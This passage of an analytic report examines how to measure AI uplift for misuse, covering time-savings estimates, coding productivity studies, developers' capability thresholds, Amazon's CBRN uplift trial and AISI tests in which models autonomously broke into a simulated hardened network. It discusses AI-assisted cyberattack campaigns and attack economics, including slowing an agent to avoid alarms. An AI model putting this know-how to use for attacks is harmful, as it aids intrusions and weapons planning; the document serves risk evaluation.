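2. A second model, acting as a judge, decided which requests had succeeded. It then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, and so did setting up the agents.
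3. Deng estimated the human time by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents.
4. She divided the first time by the second.

time savings factor = estimated human time without AI / human time spent with AI

If a person typed messages in six windows, and the judge estimated the results at five hours of work, the factor is 5. The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two agents running at once, while most of the others averaged just over one.

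The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but Deng had only 34 human estimates to compare them with. Averaging over thousands of sessions would reduce random errors of this size, but it would not correct the judge's tendency to give longer times than the humans did.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applies a similar method to 100,000 conversations. Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that people completed them in 80 percent less time with it, a speed-up of 5. Claude estimated both times, whereas Deng took the human time from the log. Claude also had no data on what people did after the conversation. If someone spends 18 minutes in the chat on a 90-minute task and another 18 minutes checking the answer elsewhere, the saving falls from 80 to 60 percent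 and the speed-up from 5 to 2.5.

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the real times on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. In an attacker's log, this error would give too much weight to quick routine commands and too little to a difficult exploit.

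An analyst can also apply the method to finished work when there is no transcript. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models estimate how long each accepted change to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken without AI. Among 41 core contributors in the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of working days contained an estimated 24 hours or more of unassisted work, compared with 2 percent a year earlier. For a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

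### Why these estimates are usually too high

People do different work when AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the time saved on the tasks people did before they had AI, the time saved on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two time savings.

In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making code changes. A document takes one hour and a code change takes five. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The engineer's old output of four documents and 0.8 code changes now takes 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.67. The new output of four documents and four code changes would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes,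 it rises by a factor of 2.24. Transcripts contain only the new tasks, so estimates based on them give the highest of the three figures.

Some of the work that people would not have done without AI may be worth very little. For one METR staff member, such work made up about 47 percent of the estimated unassisted time. If that work were worthless, a time savings factor of 5 would represent only a 2.65-fold gain.

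Errors inflate the estimates too. Deng's judge tended to count a task as successful if the person left without complaining, and it missed cases where someone undid the work in a later session. According to The Decoder, Anthropic roughly halved its productivity forecasts after measuring how often Claude fails, and the failures were more common on the complex tasks where AI could save the most time. Transcripts also leave out the time people spend working without AI. Someone who spends four hours coding at 4 times the normal speed and four hours in meetings has an overall speed-up of 2.5 times.

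### More code and fewer releases

Studies of developers' finished work show how much of the saved time turns into results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, because many current developers with no recorded AI tool may still use one privately.

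| Measure of work | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The three kinds of tool are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. New apps became more common in four large app marketplaces, but their total use did not grow.

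Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Someone still has to review the code and prepare the release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that code and human work can't replace each other at all. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights:

output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3)]^(−1/3)

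If both inputs start at 1 and code rises to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise. The paper attributes a smaller, 1.46-fold increase to AI, after comparing each developer before and after adoption and adjusting for changes that affected everyone. The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the exact figure is uncertain.

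The extra pull requests were larger than before and included more new features, so developers were not just splitting their work to meet the target. But the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and automated review took over much of the rest. The share of changes that were reverted stayed steady, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse, but this measure would miss bugs nobody had noticed. The two studies don't conflict, because pull requests are an intermediate product and He and colleagues did not measure releases.

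Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, shows one way to estimate output from activity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic model gives a gain in output of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. Kwa estimates about 2.5, and thinks it could be nearer 2 if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), citing an assessment by METR, reported that Anthropic's AI development as a whole, which also depends on computing power, was about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,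 so outsiders can't check that figure properly.

The 30 percent figure for releases shouldn't be applied to attacks, because an attacker needs no colleague to approve the code and no customers to adopt it, and can tolerate errors that a company could not. But attacks have their own bottlenecks. An extortion gang that breaks into three times as many companies still has to find out what it has stolen, negotiate with each victim and launder the money.

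### Applying the method to an attacker's logs

An AI provider could use Deng's method on an attacker's sessions, since it has the prompts and the model's actions with the time of each. It would need to change several of her rules:

- **The comparison.** The judge should assume an intruder who already has ordinary scanners and scripts.
- **Success.** A developer who moves on without complaint is probably satisfied, but an attacker may move on because a stolen password didn't work, so the judge shouldn't treat silence as success.
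- **Failed work.** Hacking normally involves dead ends, so an analyst could give one estimate that counts failures as zero and another that includes a normal number of them.
- **Human time.** Ten-minute windows are too coarse for an operator who only approves an agent's proposals. Six approvals of two minutes each, the shortest that Anthropic reported for GTG-1002, would count as an hour instead of 12 minutes. Prompts that the attacker's software sends automatically can also look like typed messages.

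The attack on Mexican government agencies shows how much the result depends on such choices. By Deng's rule, the operator's 1,088 prompts amount to at most 181 hours of human time, or about 60 hours if each window contained three prompts on average. If a competent intruder needed one minute for each of the AI's 5,317 commands, the job would have taken 89 hours without AI, and the time savings factor would be about 1.5, using the 60-hour estimate. At ten minutes per command, it would be about 15. Someone with the full logs could narrow this range, but the published counts aren't enough to do so.

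If investigators have only the attacker's tools, they could follow Epoch AI and estimate how long it would take to write them. They would first have to run the tools, because recovered malware, unlike an accepted change to Codex, may never have worked.

A single factor for all attackers would also be misleading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know the subject better. Skilled attackers may therefore save more time than beginners. Practice may also increase the savings. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain grew from about 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine, though they could not separate the effect of practice from that of improved models. Demirer and colleagues found a similar rise but attribute it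 mainly to better models, which would benefit a new attacker immediately.

### What an attacker gains from saved time

The most direct gain is more targets per person:

attacks per month = working hours per month / human hours per attack

Suppose an attacker works 160 hours a month, and AI cuts the human work per attempt from 40 hours to 10. The attacker can then make 16 attempts a month instead of four. If 10 percent succeed, the attacker averages 1.6 break-ins a month instead of 0.4. Even if the AI's mistakes lower the success rate, the attacker will still break in more often than before as long as the rate stays above 2.5 percent. The gain will be smaller if the attacker has already used up the easiest targets.

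Saved time also lowers the cost of each attempt, so weaker prospects become worth attacking. An attack is profitable on average if:

chance of success × proceeds > human hours × value of an hour + other costs

An attempt with a 2 percent chance of stealing $20,000 is worth $400 on average. If it took 40 hours of work at $50 an hour, it would cost $2,000, and a rational criminal would leave the target alone. If AI reduced the work to five hours and cost $50 to use, the attempt would cost $300 and be profitable. AI use can cost more than that. At the company in He and colleagues' study, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Attackers who use stolen accounts avoid that cost.

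Elapsed time matters most to defenders, and AI can change it by a very different factor from labour. Suppose a security team reviews its alerts once every 24 hours, and an attack that triggers an alert immediately is equally likely to start at any time of day. The chance that the attack finishes before the next review is 1 − d/24, where d is its length in hours. A 24-hour attack is always caught in time, a 12-hour attack finishes first half the time, and a three-hour attack finishes first 87.5 percent of the time. An AI that saves the attacker labour but runs just as long, for example overnight, doesn't change these chances. Working faster can also set off more alarms, so an attacker may deliberately slow an agent down.

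### When saved time makes no difference

Saving time on one task shortens an operation only if something else is waiting for that task. Suppose someone planning a weapon needs two weeks to write a plan and six weeks to obtain a material, and can do both at once. An AI that writes the plan in a day leaves the total at six weeks. If the person can't order the material until the plan is ready, the same AI cuts the total from eight weeks to just over six. An investigator therefore needs to know the order of the steps as well as how long each one takes.

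In many kinds of misuse, waiting determines how long the work takes. Cells in a laboratory need days to grow, however quickly someone wrote the protocol. A romance fraudster may have to spend weeks gaining a victim's trust, and an intruder who has sent a phishing email has to wait until somebody opens it. AI can help with such delays only by running many attempts at once, which works better for emails than for experiments that each need their own equipment and materials.

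Access can also limit how much AI helps. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to travel to each property. A person without a laboratory or a virus sample gains little from a faster literature review, and an attacker whose target has no exploitable flaw will only fail sooner. Failing sooner still has some value if the attacker has other targets to try, as a criminal looking for money usually does and a spy who needs one particular ministry less often does.

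Even if the operation takes just as long, saving labour can change who is able to carry it out. If planning takes one person's evenings instead of three people's full-time work, the planner needs fewer accomplices, and fewer people could inform the police.

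## What the safety frameworks' thresholds ask for

The wording of a capability threshold determines which measure is relevant. Developers' thresholds for weapons usually refer to counterfactual uplift for a stated kind of person, while those for AI research refer to faster progress or the replacement of researchers. OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks concerns what a model can do by itself.

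The wording changes often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the February rewrite also changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

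The table below uses that version, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework with its August 2026 restatement of the cyber threshold, and Amazon's 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework. OpenAI calls its two levels "High" and "Critical".

| Threshold | What the model can do | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | None stated | Counterfactual uplift |
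| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace rare specialists on a well-funded team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Counterfactual uplift |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help novices create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | Counterfactual uplift |
| Amazon, weapons | Enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Public research and tools | Counterfactual uplift |
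| Amazon, cyberattacks | Enable a moderately skilled person to find and exploit valuable new flaws | Public research and tools | Counterfactual uplift |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks, Critical | Attack hardened systems without human help | None | Unaided performance |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | For pace, the fastest sustained rate without much AI help | Replacement or acceleration |
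| OpenAI, AI research, High | Add as much as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Added labour |

An AI that performed 90 percent of the steps in an attack would cross one of these thresholds only if it also met the description in the second column, because none of them is defined by the share of tasks an AI performs.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and AI research

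Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. A trial with novices, like Active Site's, is a reasonable way to test part of this threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that the team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The resulting weapon would have to be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. A trial with novices provides almost no evidence about whether a model meets this threshold, and a developer could hardly recruit enough teams of this kind to run a proper trial.

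The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework refers to uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale, for both weapons and cyberattacks. A trial can estimate only one of the three factors in expected harm, the chance of success.

Anthropic's current policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so Claude's share of the GTG-1002 campaign could not have crossed one, however large it was. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks and handles other misuse through its usage rules and other work.

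OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems "without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The GTG-1002 campaign met neither description, because people approved the main steps and the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques. An AI that broke into thousands of badly protected websites by itself would not qualify either, because the targets must be hardened.

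Anthropic's threshold for AI research can also be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, and the doubling plausibly owes much to automated research and not to more staff or computing power. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

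Anthropic's threshold requires far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic revised the wording because readers could have taken it to mean productivity. The coding speed-ups that METR and others have measured are therefore only indirect evidence about the threshold, since a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told investors it had reached this decision "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic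 expects as well as one it has observed.

Others thought Anthropic might have crossed a threshold sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the acceleration threshold itself "has already been crossed".

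Scripps News reported METR's finding that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this doesn't settle whether Anthropic's condition on pace is met. The condition compares current progress with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling the pace of a year earlier would satisfy the condition if that pace was already at least as fast as the baseline, but might not if progress had slowed by then.

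### The comparisons in frameworks and laws

OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so later chatbots can't make its models look less helpful. Amazon's baseline is public research and tools, which can improve every year. A model that would have crossed Amazon's threshold in 2024 might not cross it in 2027, because other public tools may provide the same help by then.

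Fixed baselines are harder to reproduce in a trial. Researchers can keep AI away from a control group for a few weeks, as Active Site did, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from chatbots. Websites have also changed since 2021, and some now contain text written by AI. To approximate Anthropic's example of a world with only the AI of 2023, researchers could give the control group a model from that year. The group would probably use it better than people did in 2023, which would make the newer model's uplift look smaller.

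California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, contains its own baseline. It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level assistance with weapons, but it excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, such as in a textbook or on a website. Other foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, don't count as other sources, so a developer can't rely on the information being available from a competitor's chatbot.

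That exception resembles OpenAI's defence after the Las Vegas explosion, but it covers only the information itself, not a chatbot's help in finding and combining it. A court would have to decide whether a tailored answer is "substantially similar" to ten web pages that each contain part of it.

SB 53's clause on cyberattacks covers those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A campaign like GTG-1002's would probably fall outside that clause even if it caused a billion dollars of damage, because operators approved the main steps. A prosecutor might argue that two minutes of approval after four hours of work is not meaningful oversight. In such a case, the record of what the operators checked and rejected would matter more than the AI's share of the actions.

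The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, uses broader language. For both weapons and cyberattacks, it refers to models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase their potential impact. Lowering barriers means giving counterfactual uplift to people who could not otherwise attack. Increasing impact also covers helping an experienced group do more damage than it already could. The Code lists human uplift studies among the possible evaluation methods, but it does not define "significantly" by a year, a set of tools or a number. Signatories have to define their own risk levels.

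### How Amazon turned a threshold into a test

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Amazon has published an unusually complete attempt to specify them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* described how Amazon's researchers turned each part of the wording of the company's threshold into a criterion and then tested an unreleased model.

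Amazon defined "non-expert" by how much relevant coursework a participant had done. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. For nuclear weapons, they needed no coursework and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. Amazon required some training in the first three categories because people with none would be unlikely to act successfully on a model's advice. It excluded more skilled people partly because their existing ability would "inflate" the measured effect. That reason is weak because a control group of equally skilled people would have the same ability. A better reason, which Amazon also gave, is that its threshold concerns people whom a model newly enables, so testing experts would measure something else.

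To define the scope of the threat, Amazon gave every participant in a given field the same fictional attacker, target and budget. The plans had to run from acquiring resources to deployment and aim for at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which was about obtaining and smuggling material. Nobody carried out any part of a plan.

More than 7,000 people received invitations, and Amazon ended up with 527 usable participants. It divided them into three groups in each field:

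- One group spent six hours writing a plan with a search engine. On a second day, its members had four hours to revise the plan with the model.
- A control group wrote a plan with a search engine and did not return.
- A third group had the model from the start and did not return.

This design let Amazon separate "generative" uplift (help with writing a new plan) from "revisionist" uplift (help with improving an existing one). It measured generative uplift by comparing the group that had the model from the start with everyone who had planned without it, and revisionist uplift by comparing each revised plan with the same person's original.

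The comparison for revised plans has a serious flaw, because nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve a draft if they get four more hours and a night's sleep, so some of the measured gain may not have come from the model. Another group that revised its plans with only a search engine would have shown how much of the gain did.

The study's baseline is also narrower than the one in Amazon's wording. The researchers define material uplift as an increase in capability "over what is achievable using other publicly available research or tools". Competitors' chatbots surely count as public tools by December 2026, but the control condition provided only a traditional search engine. The study may therefore overstate the model's uplift under the written threshold.

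Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Facilitators removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" that would have revealed its help. Each plan received two scores from technical specialists and two from people who know how terrorists and criminals operate. Additional graders scored the plan if those scores were far apart.

For a field to show material uplift, at least one score had to pass two tests:

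1. The difference had to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
2. The increase had to be at least a tenth of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for an estimated chance of success.

Both tests had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Amazon also set separate criteria for expert-level instruction and for reliability, and it would declare the threshold crossed only if the model met all of them.

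| Field | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery with the model | Historical rate used as the limit | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The instruction criterion required an expert-level rating in at least 10 percent of cases, and the model met it in every field. Yet Amazon confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. In the chemical field, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69 percent of cases, but participants who had the model's help did not write materially better plans by Amazon's rule. A developer that tested only the quality of the model's answers would have flagged all four fields.

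Radiological weapons also met the reliability criterion, partly because their limit was only 7 percent. Amazon took its limits from databases of real plots and thefts, and only three of the 42 radiological plots led to the use of a weapon. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 19.5 percent, but the experts' estimate of 23 percent is above that range. The criterion does not measure uplift, because it compares plans on paper with the record of real attackers.

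The experts disagreed about reliability. For biological plans, technical specialists estimated a 7 percent chance of delivery, while specialists in terrorism and crime estimated 25 percent. Amazon used the lower figure. That choice is defensible because an attack has to succeed both technically and operationally, but it made a finding of danger less likely.

The results for the other three fields are weaker evidence of safety than the "no" in the table suggests. In the chemical field, 45 people had the model from the start and 92 first planned without it. If individual estimates varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, and Amazon corrected for all of the roughly 29 scores on each plan, a true improvement of 10 points in one score would have reached statistical significance only about a third of the time. The rule rarely produces false positives but could easily miss an effect that Amazon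 would consider material.

Even so, the study led Amazon to train the model against the kinds of help that had produced the radiological result and to update its content filters. Amazon then repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

### A cyber threshold decided without human subjects

Testing for OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold requires no novices or control group, because the threshold concerns what a model does without human help. OpenAI also used a different standard of proof from Amazon, whose rule required significant evidence that its model was dangerous. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments of an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It therefore tightened security immediately and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

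OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It was the first model the company placed at this level, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an outside test on 1 December. It used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) that represents a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help and without any deliberately planted route. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High but not Critical, never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped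 its twelfth.

Each run began on an attacker's machine that was connected to the network but had no passwords for it. The models received no guidance beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, built their own tools and devised new techniques. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

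Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
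- An error in the router's setup let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

Disabling the safeguards is appropriate for this threshold, since OpenAI uses the rating to decide how strong the safeguards need to be. The setup error matters more, because it let the models skip an early stage of the attack, and OpenAI's wording refers to attacks from start to finish. Other conditions could have held the models back, as AISI pointed out that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person steering the agent might improve the results.

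Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent, but only against the Zero Energy network under these conditions. The runs fit OpenAI's description of a model that devises new strategies against a hardened target when given only a goal. They are much weaker evidence of an ability to find and exploit flaws in many real-world critical systems, because Zero Energy is a single simulated network. It is also small and has no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

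The security company Irregular ran a test that included real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, compared with 14 to 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. These results confirm a large advance over the older model, but whether they amount to "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgement.

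AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so its result does not directly show whether they meet a threshold like Amazon's, which concerns uplift for a moderately skilled person. The uplift for a novice could still be very large. A novice who would have almost no chance of succeeding alone would need only to state the goal, provided they had the model without safeguards, could set it up and had access to a similar network.

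## Which measure should count towards a threshold

Developers set capability thresholds to limit harm, so a threshold should rest on whatever best predicts how much harm a model adds. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines that risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. For misuse, the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula depends on how many people try and how often each of them does:

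expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

### Where each measure enters

Time saved mainly raises the number of attempts per actor, while counterfactual uplift mainly raises the chance of success. Uplift can also increase the number of actors, because people who had no chance before may now think an attempt is worthwhile.

Task share matters only indirectly, because it is not a factor in the formula. If an AI does most of the work, an operation may need fewer people. Suppose each member of a crew has an independent 10 percent chance of backing out or going to the police. A crew of five then goes ahead 59 percent of the time and a single person 90 percent, so an AI that replaces four accomplices raises the number of attempts by about half. A high task share can also mean that nobody is there to notice that a target is a hospital and call off the operation.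 But the percentage alone doesn't show that either effect occurred. Claude had a high task share in the GTG-1002 operation, yet the human operators approved the main steps.

The measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose 100 skilled groups each attempt four attacks a year. Ten percent of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $40 million a year. There are also 10,000 novices who each try once a year and fail. Model A does most of the skilled groups' work, so each group can make ten attempts a year. Model B does only the few things that novices can't do.

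| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | 100 skilled groups | 10,000 novices |
| Task share | 90% | 5% |
| Attempts per actor | 4 → 10 | 1 → 1 |
| Chance of success | 10% → 10% | 0% → 0.4% |
| Added harm per year | $60 million | $40 million |

A developer who looks at task share or time saved will worry about Model A, but a trial of success rates will show no effect from Model A and an infinite ratio for Model B. Model A adds more expected harm only if the number of novices stays the same. If the prospect of success persuades twice as many novices to try, Model B adds $80 million. Researchers can't learn from a trial how many novices would try, because they recruit the participants themselves.

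### Estimates for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimated the four factors for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. The team, led by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. It then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Finally, it drew random values from the estimated ranges many times and multiplied them to get a distribution of annual damage.

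This method therefore uses both unaided capability and counterfactual uplift. Human or simulated experts estimate the uplift from the benchmark result.

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the change across scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. A developer who measured only success rates would therefore miss part of the added risk in many scenarios. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to AI tools that mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and partly to estimates that left out extreme values that the baseline included. The second explanation means some of the fall is an artefact.

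These results also depend less on human experts than the method suggests. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the others, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where the team could compare the two, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

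The human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. Their disagreement about the number of attackers and the damage also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a value only a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

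### Estimates for epidemics

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asks how much a hypothetical trial result should raise estimates of the chance of an epidemic. In this trial, AI enables an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. Righetti considers only attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation.

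His model multiplies the number of people of each type by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past other obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and by the number of deaths if it does. Without safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 percent range for the second figure is about 1,200 to 305,000.

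Much of the increase comes from ability and willingness rising together. If 10 percent of STEM graduates could make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million wanted to try and only that changed, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. An AI that makes an attack easier could also make it more attractive, and a trial of laboratory skills measures only the first effect.

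Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. In their median estimates, the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Some reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. The medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first.

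Active Site's trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not reached the 10-percentage-point increase in success that Righetti assumes as his starting point. The trial's confidence interval for the difference in success extended only to 6.9 points. The comparison is loose because most participants had not yet graduated and had eight weeks to complete somewhat different tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a broader survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if an AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The latter figure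 fell to 0.4 percent with both better defences against users who trick models into answering dangerous requests and compulsory screening of orders and customers by synthetic DNA companies.

Most participants expected the troubleshooting result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had achieved it by April 2025. When the institute surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, before they knew the result of Active Site's trial, their median estimate of the risk was still 0.3 percent. The two medians aren't strictly comparable, because the second group differed from the first and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, if the experts had meant their forecast literally, one would expect a figure nearer 1.5 percent. Perhaps many had not heard about o3's score, or thought the result less important once a model had achieved it. Either way, a developer should hesitate to treat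 such a score as a measure of risk.

Forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. According to Parry and colleagues, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. For a hypothetical future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeed with AI and 5 percent without it, the forecasters' median estimate was 0.7 percent. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would thus slightly more than double the estimated risk, which makes sense because people would still need materials and a motive, and because the forecasts included accidents.

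### What each measure has in its favour

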